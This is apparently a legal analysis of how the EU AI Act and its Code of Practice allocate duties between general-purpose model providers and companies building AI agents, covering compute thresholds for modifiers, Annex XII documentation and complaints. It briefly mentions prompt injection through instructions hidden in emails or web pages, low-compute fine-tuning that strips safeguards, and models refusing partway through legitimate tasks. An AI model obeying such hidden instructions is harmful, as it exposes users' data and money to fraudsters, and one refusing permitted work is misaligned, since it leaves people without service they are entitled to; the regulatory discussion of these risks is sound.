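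The definitions favour the strict reading. On this reading, as Nannini and colleagues write, an agent built on another company's model creates two separate regulatory objects, each with its own provider and duties. This separation makes clear which duties each company has. It also places responsibility with the company that can act, since the model developer cannot see or change the invoice firm's payment limit. Nannini and colleagues also want agents' privileges restricted outside the model, which means in the scaffolding.

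The strict reading is hard to reconcile with Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from the development, placing on the market or use of their models. The Code's glossary defines use as use by the signatory "or other actors". Other actors mostly use a model inside a system, so a provider that ignored systems would ignore most of the use. The definition of systemic risk also covers foreseeable negative effects that can spread across the value chain, the series of companies between the developer and the final user. The Act also treats a model's autonomy and tool use as grounds for designating it as a systemic-risk model. It would be odd if tools could bring a provider under Article 55 but be left out of the assessment it requires.

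Gardhouse and colleagues point out that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only within a particular agent's architecture, tools and operating environment, which is a good reason not to make providers answerable for every agent. But they also argue that some risks are best handled in the model, for instance by limiting its capacity to reproduce sensitive training data, because otherwise every agent builder would have to add much the same safeguard. A provider needs to know roughly what agents look like to choose such safeguards well.

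The Code limits how much the provider must anticipate. Recital (b) covers only what is reasonably foreseeable, and the duty to describe integrations covers only what the provider knows. A popular open-source framework is foreseeable scaffolding. Its publisher has no duties as a provider under the Act, but a model developer can download the framework and see what its model does inside it. The developer should also expect agents that pay invoices, but it need not find out what private instructions the invoice firm has given its own agent.

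Staes-Polet, speaking for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, took a broader view of the model provider's role. He said that Chapter V makes model providers think about downstream uses, and that if a program such as the open-source agent AutoGPT uses their models, they "also need to be held liable". The first claim fits the functional reading, but the second goes further than the texts. Articles 53 and 55 require providers to document, inform, assess and mitigate, but neither makes a provider liable for another company's badly designed agent.

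Treating the scaffolding as literally part of the model would also be a mistake. The invoice firm would then be modifying a general-purpose model whenever it edited its instructions, and might become a model provider. The publisher of an open-source framework would be distributing parts of other companies' models. Nothing in the Act suggests that the legislature wanted either result.

The functional reading is the better one for systemic-risk models. It is consistent with the definitions, since each company keeps its role, and it gives effect to Article 55 and the Code's operative measures, which are hard to reconcile with the strict reading. It is still an interpretation, however. *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) quotes Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, as saying that many of the most consequential provisions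 on general-purpose AI admit more than one reasonable interpretation. The Code is also voluntary, so a provider that has not signed could defend the strict reading, but it would then have to convince the Commission that assessing the model alone covers the risks of its use.

### What depends on the choice

The choice determines whether anyone has to assess the model and scaffolding together before people use them. Most agents are not high-risk systems, so their builders do not have to carry out the risk management in Chapter III. If the model provider may also disregard scaffolding, an agent built on a very capable model could reach the market without the Act requiring either company to assess what the two parts can do together. On the functional reading, the model provider must at least consider that kind of agent, even if it never sees the particular product.

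The choice of reading also matters when a developer adds code execution to its own model that is already on the market. On the strict reading, the model has not changed and there may be nothing new to report. Under the Code, access to additional tools is an example of a change that can require an updated Model Report, so a developer that has signed must consider whether the new tool undermines its earlier conclusion that the risks were acceptable.

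An agent builder's own duties are the same whether scaffolding counts as part of the model or part of the system. Nannini and colleagues advise agent providers to start by listing the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather than classifying its architecture. This advice suits the invoice firm, because its obligations depend on what its agent does with suppliers' data and money.

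A builder should nevertheless be careful about how much it attributes to the model. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of the application AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers and not the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the content. The case was decided under Chinese law, but a European court could reason similarly about an agent whose instructions led the model into harmful behaviour.

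The functional reading has no comparable basis for models without systemic risk. Article 55 and the Safety and Security chapter do not apply to them, and Article 53 contains no duty to assess risks. An agent builder that chooses one of these models can expect information about the model itself but cannot assume that the provider has considered what happens when the model gets a browser, a memory and a payment account.

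## When does an agent builder become the provider of the model?

An agent builder rarely becomes the provider of the model. The Commission treats a company that changes another company's model as the provider of the changed model only if the change is large, which it judges mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Scaffolding involves no training, so on this test it never makes the builder a model provider, however much ability it adds. A builder can still become one without training anything if it brings into the EU a model whose supplier has excluded the EU market.

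These rules come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the obligations took effect. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

### When a model is general-purpose

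The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no numerical threshold, so the Commission set one. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, images from text, or video from text. The threshold is based on recital 98 of the Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. The Commission estimated that eight models of roughly that size each took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

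This threshold is low. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be.

The criterion is only indicative, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a smaller model that competently does a wide range of tasks is general-purpose. By the same reasoning, a firm that trains its own model only to read invoices does not become the provider of a general-purpose model.

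### The one-third rule

Recital 97 says that companies can modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes a provider. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data.) The Commission considers the modifier a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one third of the compute that went into the original model.

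A builder that does not know the original figure, and cannot estimate it, uses a fallback:

- for a systemic-risk model, a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP;
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The second fallback can be much stricter than the rule it replaces. If an ordinary model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a builder that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider. If the builder doesn't know the training figure, its limit is about ninety times lower, so it is worth asking the supplier.

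The Commission's draft set a fixed limit instead. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, a modification counted if it used more than roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the compute that then made a model general-purpose. The Commission justifies the relative limit by pointing out that training on the same additional data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the size of the model.

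The European Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines since July 2025. It repeated the one-third rule and both fallbacks unchanged in its FAQ in April 2026, and in May 2026 the download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 text. A client memo from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but this looks like a mistake for 2025.

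### A fine-tuning run in numbers

CMS describes the typical modifier as a company that specialises a model for a sector or function before building it into its own system. Suppose an agent builder does this with a model that took just over 10^25 FLOP to train, so the Act presumes systemic risk. To make the model use the builder's tools more reliably, the builder fine-tunes it on records of tasks in which an agent used them successfully.

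For large language models, the guidelines approximate training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model processes). If the model has 100 billion parameters, 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens. The builder has 50,000 records of 10,000 tokens each and trains on them three times, for a total of 1.5 billion tokens.

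The builder may also have to count the compute that produced the records. For systemic-risk models, the Commission counts the compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, including data the company discarded. Suppose the builder had the model attempt 500,000 tasks and kept the one in ten attempts that succeeded. Generating a token takes roughly a third of the compute of training on it, so if the attempts were of similar length, generating all of them would take about three times the compute of training once on the ones kept.

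| Step | Tokens processed | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original training | 17 trillion | 10^25 |
| One-third threshold | | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Training on 50,000 records, three times over | 1.5 billion | 9 × 10^20 |
| Generating 500,000 attempts | 5 billion | 10^21 |
| Same attempts, if the model rereads the whole text at each of 20 calls | about 50 billion | 10^22 |

The training compute is about 1/3,700 of the threshold. With the most compute-intensive way of generating the attempts, the total is about 1/300 of the threshold. The builder would need about 185 million records of the same length to reach the threshold through training alone. The result could have been different under the draft's fixed limit of 3 × 10^21 FLOP, because the total with generation included is about 10^22 FLOP.

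Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the outcome, can use far more compute. If the builder had the model make 100 million attempts of the same length and trained once on all of them, the total would be about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. Five such runs would together exceed the threshold, though none would alone. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines leave open whether successive modifications add up, and advises modifiers to keep a running count. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the criterion today and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

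Many builders fine-tune through an API, and they may not have to make this calculation. They upload the records, and the developer trains the model on its own servers and keeps the weights. In a footnote, the Commission says that whether the developer or the builder is the modifier depends on the case, and that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the developer is the modifier, the one-third rule does not apply, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses.

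### Why scaffolding never counts

The invoice firm's scaffolding changes no parameters, so the firm uses no training compute. Testing the agent and running it for customers add none either, because the guidelines don't count evaluation as training compute and ordinary use is not training.

Under the Commission's general rule for systemic-risk models, a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This does not include compute that a builder uses in an automated search for better instructions, even if the builder uses a great deal and the agent becomes much more capable. As the previous section explained, scaffolding is outside the model, so the search does not change the model.

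The test can therefore produce odd results. The builder that searched for better instructions has no model duties, while one that uses a huge amount of compute on fine-tuning and gains very little is presumed to be a model provider. The second builder could argue that its modification caused no significant change, since the threshold is only indicative.

### Is compute the right test?

The best argument for a compute threshold is practical. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a 2025 paper comparing possible triggers for regulating companies that modify models, describes compute as relatively easy to measure and likely to single out the companies with the most resources, though it also lists drawbacks. A builder can estimate its compute before it starts, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a small firm does not need to commission tests to find out whether Chapter V applies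 to it.

A compute threshold also suits the duties in Article 53 fairly well, because a company that used a lot of compute has probably used a lot of new data that it can document and check for copyright problems. The firm in the example, by contrast, has only 50,000 records of its own agent at work.

The compute threshold is a much worse fit for risk. A little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and a company can stop just below the threshold. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". This matters more than usual for agents, because a small fine-tuning run may turn a model that often gets payments wrong into one that makes them reliably.

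In principle, the Commission could still treat the builder as a provider in such a case. Its basic test is whether the change to the model is significant, and Orrick notes that compute is not the only criterion that could establish this. However, the Commission says in a separate Q&A that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A builder can reasonably rely on that, though the Commission reserves the right to assess each case individually.

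Sun and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal to judge modified models by how much their behaviour has changed, measured directly or through proxies. This would catch the removal of safeguards. But it would require agreement on what to measure, and every company that fine-tunes a model would have to do the measuring, including the small ones the Commission wanted to spare. The Commission has left open the possibility of using benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose, but has not yet done so for modifications.

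When a modification falls below the compute threshold, it is unclear who is responsible for the modified model. In Orrick's reading, the original provider implicitly remains responsible, even though the Act gives it no right to be told what the modifier changed. If nobody updates the documentation, there is less of the transparency that Chapter V is meant to create. Orrick recommends contracts that require modifiers to report their changes. It also suggests that a company that markets the modified model under its own name becomes the provider, however much compute the modification used. This is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, under which a modifier becomes the provider "only if" the change is significant.

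For systemic-risk models, the Commission justifies the threshold partly on the ground that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider can often foresee the effects of smaller modifications. If so, its own risk assessment should cover fine-tuning that removes safeguards using little compute.

### What a modifier owes

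A builder that crosses the threshold takes on the Article 53 duties, but only for what it changed. Its documentation, for the authorities and for companies that build on the modified model, covers the modification. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content cover the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, unless the open-source exemption applies.

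The guidelines explicitly limit the Article 53 duties to the modification, but not the Article 55 duties for models with systemic risk. If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the builder must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The Commission's Q&A describes the burden of significant modifications as documenting the changes and the new training data, which understates what these builders must do.

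A builder who modifies an ordinary model can also push it into the systemic-risk class. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the builder adds 3 × 10^24. The builder becomes the provider because the added compute is more than a third of the original. The original model's training compute also counts towards the new model's cumulative total, which is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and above the Act's threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities.

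### When the supplier has excluded the EU

Suppose a developer outside Europe publishes a model under a licence that forbids its use or distribution in the EU, including inside other products. A software firm downloads the model in another country, writes scaffolding around it and sells the resulting agent in France. In the Commission's view, the model enters the EU market together with the agent. Normally the developer would be the model's provider, even though it supplied the model only outside the EU. Because the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the firm becomes the provider instead.

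The exclusion has to cover both distribution and use in the EU, including integration into systems meant for the EU. A licence that only denies rights to companies based in the EU would probably not be enough, because an American firm could still build an agent on the model and sell it in France without breaking the terms.

This route has no compute threshold, and the limit on a modifier's duties does not help the firm, because the firm has not modified anything. Read literally, the rule makes the firm responsible for the whole model, so it would have to document a training process it had no part in and summarise data it has never seen. If the model poses systemic risk, the firm would also have the duties under Article 55. The open-source exemption is unlikely to apply, because the Commission requires a licence that lets people use the model freely.

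Without the rule, a developer could exclude the EU, other companies could still bring its model there inside their products, and nobody would owe the Article 53 duties. The Commission puts those duties on the company that decided to bring the model in. This makes sense as a deterrent, but it is a weak way to get documentation, because the company can only obtain most of the information from the developer that excluded the EU. A builder that intends to sell in the EU should therefore check whether a model's licence excludes the EU before it writes any scaffolding.

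## What must a model provider tell those who build agents on its model?

A model provider must give agent builders a short technical description of its model, including how the model works with outside software. It must also give them enough information for a "good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do. From the description alone, the invoice firm could learn how to connect its payment service but not how often the model requests the wrong payment. The second duty is vaguer, and it is debatable whether it covers that error rate.

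### Two files for two readers

Article 53(1) of the Act requires model providers to draw up two sets of documentation and keep them up to date. The set for the authorities, under point (a), must contain at least the items in Annex XI. The set for companies that build the model into their own systems, under point (b), must contain at least the items in Annex XII.

Point (b) in the European Commission's consolidated text covers system providers who "intend to integrate" the model, so the invoice firm can ask for documentation before it has a contract. It can compare the documentation from three developers before choosing one.

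The documentation a model provider keeps for authorities is more detailed than what it gives companies that build on the model. Under the Code, a national authority can obtain parts of the authorities' version through the AI Office, in particular to assess a high-risk system whose provider did not make the model. An authority examining an agent that grades students could therefore know more about the model's training data than the company that sells the agent.

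### The items in Annex XII

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists eleven items. These seven need only a line or two each:

| Item | What it means for an agent |
| --- | --- |
| Intended tasks, and the types of system the model suits | Shows whether the provider had agents in mind at all |
| Acceptable use policy | Sets limits on what the builder may let its agent do |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Shows whether the builder can run its own copy or must call the provider's servers |
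| Versions of related software | A loop written for an old version may misread the model's replies |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Matters mostly to a builder that runs or fine-tunes the model itself |
| Licence | Decides whether the builder may modify the model or sell the agent in the EU |
| Data used for training, testing and validation | Gives the type and origin of the data and how the provider curated it, which may reveal whether the model practised on records of tool use |

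The other four items cover how an agent's parts fit together. Item 1(d) is the most important for agents because it covers how the model "interacts, or can be used to interact," with hardware or software outside the model, which includes an agent's tools. The words "can be used to" extend the item to tools that the provider does not supply, so it covers the invoice firm's payment service as well as a web search that the provider hosts. The item is required only "where applicable", but a provider that advertises function calling can hardly claim that it doesn't apply.

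Item 1(d) is weak because it is part of a "general description" of the model. A provider might satisfy the wording by stating in one sentence that the model supports function calling, but that would be of little use to anyone writing a control loop.

According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the provider of a high-risk system must also describe in its technical documentation how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, "including with other AI systems". The company with the grading agent needs the model provider's answer under item 1(d) of Annex XII to write that description. Annex XII does not mention other AI systems, but they are software, so item 1(d) probably also covers an agent that negotiates with other companies' agents.

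Item 2(a) covers the technical means required to integrate the model, such as instructions for use, infrastructure and tools. For an agent, this includes how to describe a tool to the model and how to return the result of a function call. In the item's own list, "tools" probably means aids for the builder, such as a software development kit, and not the agent's browser or email account. The item covers only what integration requires, so optional features can fall outside it.

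Items 1(g) and 2(b) overlap, and together they cover the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs. The format matters because the builder's software has to parse every function call. A good description of the output format shows whether the model's calls will always match the structure the builder has defined, but the builder still has to check the amounts in them. For example, if a German supplier bills 1.250 euros, with the point marking thousands, and the model copies the figure unchanged, a payment service that reads the point as a decimal will pay 1.25 euros.

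The maximum input size, or context length, limits how long an agent can work before its loop has to discard text. Suppose the limit is 200,000 tokens. The firm's instructions and tool descriptions take 6,000 tokens and each step adds about 3,000, so an invoice that takes twenty steps uses about 66,000. If the agent also opens four supplier catalogues of 40,000 tokens each, the total rises to about 226,000 and exceeds the limit. If the loop then deletes the oldest text first, it will delete the instruction to match every invoice to an order.

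Annex XII requires the provider to state the maximum length of text the model can take in, but not how well the model follows early instructions when the text is long and still within that limit.

### The Code's form and the 14-day deadline

The Transparency chapter of the Code turns the annexes into three measures. Under Measure 1.1, signatories document the model when they place it on the market and update the documentation for later versions of the model. Under Measure 1.3, they keep the records accurate and protect them from unintended changes. The full text is easiest to read in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online copy.

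Measure 1.2 matters most to builders. Signatories publish contact details for builders' information requests and give builders the parts of the documentation meant for them. On request, they also provide additional information a builder needs to understand the model well and comply with the Act. Signatories must provide this within a reasonable time and "no later than 14 days of receiving the request", except in exceptional circumstances. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws and policies, has the same wording.

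The 14-day deadline comes from the Code. Article 53 of the Act sets no time limit, so a provider that has not signed the Code's Transparency chapter, such as xAI, has not committed to the 14 days. The deadline applies only to additional information. The standard items should reach builders without a request, according to the introduction to the *Model Documentation Form*, the Code's template. But Measure 1.2 also has builders use the contact details to request access, so a provider might wait to be asked, and a builder should request the items.

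The Form marks each item with crosses for its intended recipients.

| Recipients | Main items |
| --- | --- |
| Builders and authorities | Usage policy, intended uses, suitable types of system, release dates, types of input and output, type and origin of training data |
| Builders only | Technical means of integration, required hardware, required software |
| Builders get a coarser version | Number of parameters (as a range), licence (as a category) |
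| Authorities only | Design choices in training, languages and subject areas of the data, checks for bias, training compute, energy use |

Some of these choices are inconvenient for builders. A firm that wants to process Hungarian invoices cannot learn from its part of the Form how much Hungarian the training data contained. A firm that fine-tunes a model needs the original training compute to apply the one-third rule, but the Form gives that figure only to the AI Office and, more roughly, to national authorities. The firm can ask for it under Measure 1.2, arguing that it needs the figure to know its duties. A provider may answer that training compute shows nothing about what the model can do. The Commission has set a fallback threshold for modifiers who lack the figure, so it evidently expects some of them not to get it.

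The Form also leaves out parts of Annex XII that matter for agents. It has no separate row for item 1(d), on outside hardware and software, and its rows for inputs and outputs cover types and maximum sizes but not formats. The rows for required hardware and software seldom cover an agent's tools, because the model can usually be used without them. The only remaining place to describe tools is the row for technical means of integration, which has a recommended length of 100 words. A signatory could complete every row as written without mentioning function calling. It would still have to provide the information, because the annex is binding law and the Code is not.

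Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter keep a description of known integrations for the AI Office, but builders don't see it. Measure 10.1 requires the description to explain how software components "build or feed into each other", and requires signatories to keep it for at least ten years, together with their evaluation results and a description of their safety mitigations.

Article 53 does not require a builder to tell its model provider how the agent works, so the provider may know little more about the invoice agent than the text that passes through the API. The measure therefore gives the AI Office only partial information about the agents built on a model, and the best of it concerns the provider's own products.

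### The form filled in for the invoice agent

Suppose that the developer of the invoice agent's model has signed the Code, sells access through an API and offers web search as a hosted tool. The figures and wording below are invented, but a conscientious provider could fill in the tool-related rows like this:

| Row | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Suitable types of system | Conversational assistants, programming tools, and autonomous systems in which a person approves payments, contracts and deletions |
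| Input | Text, up to 200,000 tokens; images, up to 20 per request |
| Output | Text, up to 32,000 tokens, including function calls |
| Technical means of integration | The builder sends requests to a web API. Each request lists the available tools, with a name, a description and a schema for the parameters. The model returns function calls as structured text. The builder's software carries them out and returns the results, labelled as tool output. In strict mode, every call matches the schema. Web search is optional and runs on the provider's servers. |
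| Required hardware | N/A (the model runs on the provider's servers) |
| Required software | Client library 3.0 or later, or any software that can send web requests |

With these entries, the firm can write its agent's loop, knowing to turn on strict mode, label emails and web pages as tool output, and have a clerk approve payments. The first row is also useful in a dispute, because the provider has stated in writing that the model suits autonomous systems under that condition.

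A provider could complete the Form with much less. It may list unsuitable types of system instead of suitable ones, so "not for weapons or medical diagnosis" would be a valid entry, though it would not indicate how the model performs as an agent. For the technical means, the provider could write that the model is available through an API and link to its developer pages.

### What a builder needs beyond the two texts

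Neither Annex XII nor the Form expressly requires the provider to state how often the model makes a wrong function call, such as choosing the wrong tool, leaving out a parameter or inventing an order number. Small error rates add up over a long task. If the model gets 99% of its calls right and an invoice takes twenty calls, about 18% of invoices will contain at least one wrong call. At 99.9%, the share falls to 2%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the loop catches none of them. When choosing between two models, the firm would care much more about this error rate than about parameter counts.

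The same goes for resistance to instructions that a fraudster hides in an email or web page. A provider can test how often its model obeys such instructions, but the Form has no place for the result. The provider in the example recommends labelling tool output, which suggests that it has trained the model to treat such text with suspicion.

Builders also need notice when a model's behaviour changes. An update to a hosted model may make it better on average but worse at a task that an agent depends on. The Code requires providers to update their documentation only when the documented information changes in a relevant way, and the Form documents hardly any behaviour. If the new version has the same input size and usage policy, there may be nothing to update. Even when there is, no measure requires the provider to alert builders before the change.

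Such changes are harder to spot because a provider's later versions from the same training run count as one model. In its FAQ, the European Commission applies this rule even to a version sold under a new name. It does so for legal certainty, because nobody has yet found a good way to distinguish minor changes from major ones. Two versions that behave quite differently as agents can therefore share one set of documentation.

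Other gaps are less serious because a builder can close them with a few days of testing. They include how the model behaves when a tool returns an error, whether it asks for confirmation before an irreversible step, and whether its safeguards can make it refuse halfway through a legitimate task.

### Whether "a good understanding" fills the gap

Under Article 53(1)(b), the information a model provider gives system providers must enable them to have a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. It must also contain "at a minimum" the eleven items in Annex XII. If those items were always enough, the first requirement would add nothing. In the ordinary sense of the words, using tools reliably is a capability and obeying text hidden by a fraudster is a limitation. A provider that knows its model often obeys such text, but tells builders only the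 context length, has not given them a good understanding of the model.

The Code supports this reading because it has a procedure for requesting information beyond the Form, which would be pointless if the Form were complete. According to a recital of the Transparency chapter, signatories may also need to take account of market and technological developments so that the information keeps serving its purpose, though "without exceeding the Commitments".

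There are also serious arguments for a narrower duty. Builders are owed a good understanding of the model, which is less than a complete one, and Recital 101 of the AI Act calls for "proportionate" transparency measures. Error rates depend heavily on the builder's own work. A model that chooses well among three clearly described tools may choose badly among fifty vaguely described ones, so a general error rate could mislead the invoice firm. Article 53(1)(b) also does not mention running new tests, so a provider that has never measured resistance to hidden instructions could reply that it has no information to pass on.

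The best reading lies between these positions. The provider should share what it already knows about how the model generally behaves with tools, including serious weaknesses, because this knowledge concerns the model and builders cannot easily get it themselves. It does not have to measure how the model performs in a particular agent. Since it must keep the information up to date, it should also correct statements that a new version has made false. A duty to warn builders before every change is harder to find, so a builder that needs such notice has to get it by contract.

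This reading may seem to favour the company with the grading agent over the invoice firm. The duty's second purpose is to help system providers comply with the Act, and high-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy and robustness, so the grading company can say that it needs error rates to comply. The invoice firm has few duties under the Act and must rely on the first purpose, although a mistake by its agent may cost more. Recital 101 mentions obligations "under this or other regulations", which could include data protection law, but the article itself refers only to the AI Act.

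A provider could use the Code's wording to refuse the invoice firm almost all additional information. Signatories promise such information "insofar as" it is necessary for a good understanding "and" to enable compliance. On a strict reading, a builder would have to show that the information is necessary for both purposes, and a builder with few duties could rarely show that it needs the information for compliance. The drafters probably did not mean this, because another recital of the same chapter describes integration and compliance as separate reasons why builders need to understand a model.

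Annex XII lists neither performance benchmarks nor failure modes among the information providers must give integrators, but some academic work makes the duty sound more demanding. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) likens the documentation to model cards, which describe a model's benchmarks, known risks and failure modes, and concludes that the Act ensures integrators receive the information they need for their own risk management. It also says Article 53 requires providers to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes", a phrase that does not appear in the article. The paper's description fits the best system cards that developers publish voluntarily, and a builder who relied on it as a statement of the law would expect more than the Act requires.

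The Commission could settle much of this without a new law. Article 53(6) empowers it to amend Annexes XI and XII by delegated act as technology develops. Agents are a clear example of such a development, so the Commission could use this power to add an item on tool use and resistance to hidden instructions.

### Trade secrets

The duty to inform builders does not override protections for intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, and the Code repeats this for additional information. A provider can therefore refuse to explain how it trained the model to use tools. Whether it can withhold test results is less clear. It has good reason to withhold the exact texts that fooled its model, since attackers could reuse them, but the overall success rate of such attacks is much less sensitive, and a builder could estimate it by running its own tests.

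Confidentiality also doesn't always justify a refusal. Article 53(7) extends the Act's confidentiality rules to information obtained under it. According to the introduction to the Transparency chapter in Zacherl's copy, anyone who receives information from the Form must keep it confidential and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. A provider worried about competitors can give the invoice firm a figure on those terms instead of publishing it.

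### Open-source models

If the invoice firm builds on an open-source model without systemic risk, the developer does not have to give it documentation. The Code's Transparency measures don't apply either, so the firm cannot rely on the 14-day deadline.

The exemption covers fewer models than companies call "open source". In its guidelines, the Commission requires a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence for research only does not qualify, nor does one that requires companies to buy a separate licence once they pass a certain number of users. The licence may reasonably restrict use in areas of significant risk to safety or fundamental rights. The developer also may not charge for the model, which includes offering it only on the developer's own platform and making users pay or watch advertisements there. Optional paid extras, such as a premium version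 with additional tools, do not disqualify a model.

The firm still gets useful information, because the developer has to publish information on the model's use to qualify. The Commission's minimum includes the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed for integration. These overlap with the most useful parts of Annex XII. The firm loses the right to ask follow-up questions, but it has the weights, so it can test the model as much as it likes, and the model will not change unless the firm changes it.

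### Old models under new names

Because later versions count as the same model, the European Commission accepts that the grace period for models from before August 2025 may cover a version released now. The invoice firm might choose a model that came out last month and learn that the developer need not tell it anything until August 2027. The firm may be unable to check this, since the Commission concedes that whether a release counts as a new model can depend on non-public details of its training. It makes sense for the firm to ask the developer whether it regards the release as a new model.

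### Complaining to the AI Office

A builder that cannot get the information it is owed can complain to the AI Office under *Article 89*, which lets downstream providers allege any infringement of the Act. The complaint must name the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts, identify the provisions and explain why the builder thinks the provider broke them.

The Commission opened a channel for builders to complain about model providers two days before its enforcement powers began. Builders fill in and sign the form on the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* page (2026), then email it in any official EU language. They must explain why they count as downstream providers and should attach evidence where they can. They can complain about any breach of Articles 53 to 55, including inadequate handling of systemic risk.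 They cannot use the general form on the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page, which is only for complaints about AI systems.

A company that is refused documentation before signing a contract may be unable to use the complaints channel. Model providers must inform companies that intend to integrate a model, but the channel is for providers of a system built on one. A firm that asked for the documentation, received nothing and chose another supplier would have trouble showing that it qualifies.

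Complaints cannot be anonymous, although the Commission promises to treat them confidentially. The invoice firm may hesitate to accuse a company whose servers its product constantly depends on, and the developer might guess who complained from the facts of the complaint. The page sets no deadline for a decision. Before complaining, the firm should send the developer a written request that lists the missing items and explains why it needs each one. If the developer has signed the Transparency chapter, the firm will usually get an answer within 14 days. If the developer refuses or doesn't reply, the firm can attach the dated request and any refusal to its complaint.

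## What do model providers publish for agent builders in practice?

Model providers publish a lot about how to connect a model to tools, and much less about how reliably or safely the model uses those tools. Two recent studies measured public disclosure, one for finished agents and one for model providers. Neither can show what providers send customers on request.

### Thirty agents and their missing safety information

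*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. It covers general-purpose products, chosen from 95 candidates, that needed little set-up, acted with some autonomy, and had a large audience or a prominent developer. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five operated a browser or a computer, and thirteen were platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows. The invoice agent would not have qualified, because it does only one job.

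The researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demos, and ran no tests of their own. A second annotator reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the Index's 1,350 fields. Well over half of these gaps (135) were among the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact. Business platforms had 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications.

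Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Only four agents had their own system card, a developer's report on a product's tests and safeguards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Elsewhere in the paper the count is two, so the category is not a sharp one.)

All four come from companies that train their own models. A firm that builds on one of those models can read the card, but the card describes another company's agent. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts and needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout. The invoice firm's agent runs a different loop with different permissions, so the firm cannot assume that OpenAI's results hold for its own product.

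HubSpot, a business software company, is closer to the usual case. Its customers make agents by filling in templates, and its platform runs only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot says it uses a protective software layer and had a security firm test its systems by attacking them, but it gives no method or results. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and that its customers cannot inspect how the model behaves.

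These gaps do not show that any model provider broke Article 53. The annotators recorded features of the agents, not of the underlying models, and most of the companies in the sample are agent builders. Nearly all of them depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A builder may publish no safety results because its model provider gave it none, or because it chooses not to share them. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient, which is fair for reporting to the public, but the Index is only indirect evidence of what builders receive.

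### Thirteen model developers and 100 indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the flagship models of 13 developers, as of May 2025, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use downstream. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers wrote the other six, including those on Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, from public sources. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

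Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may come from a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18 and xAI 14. This was still the latest edition on the project's page in July 2026.

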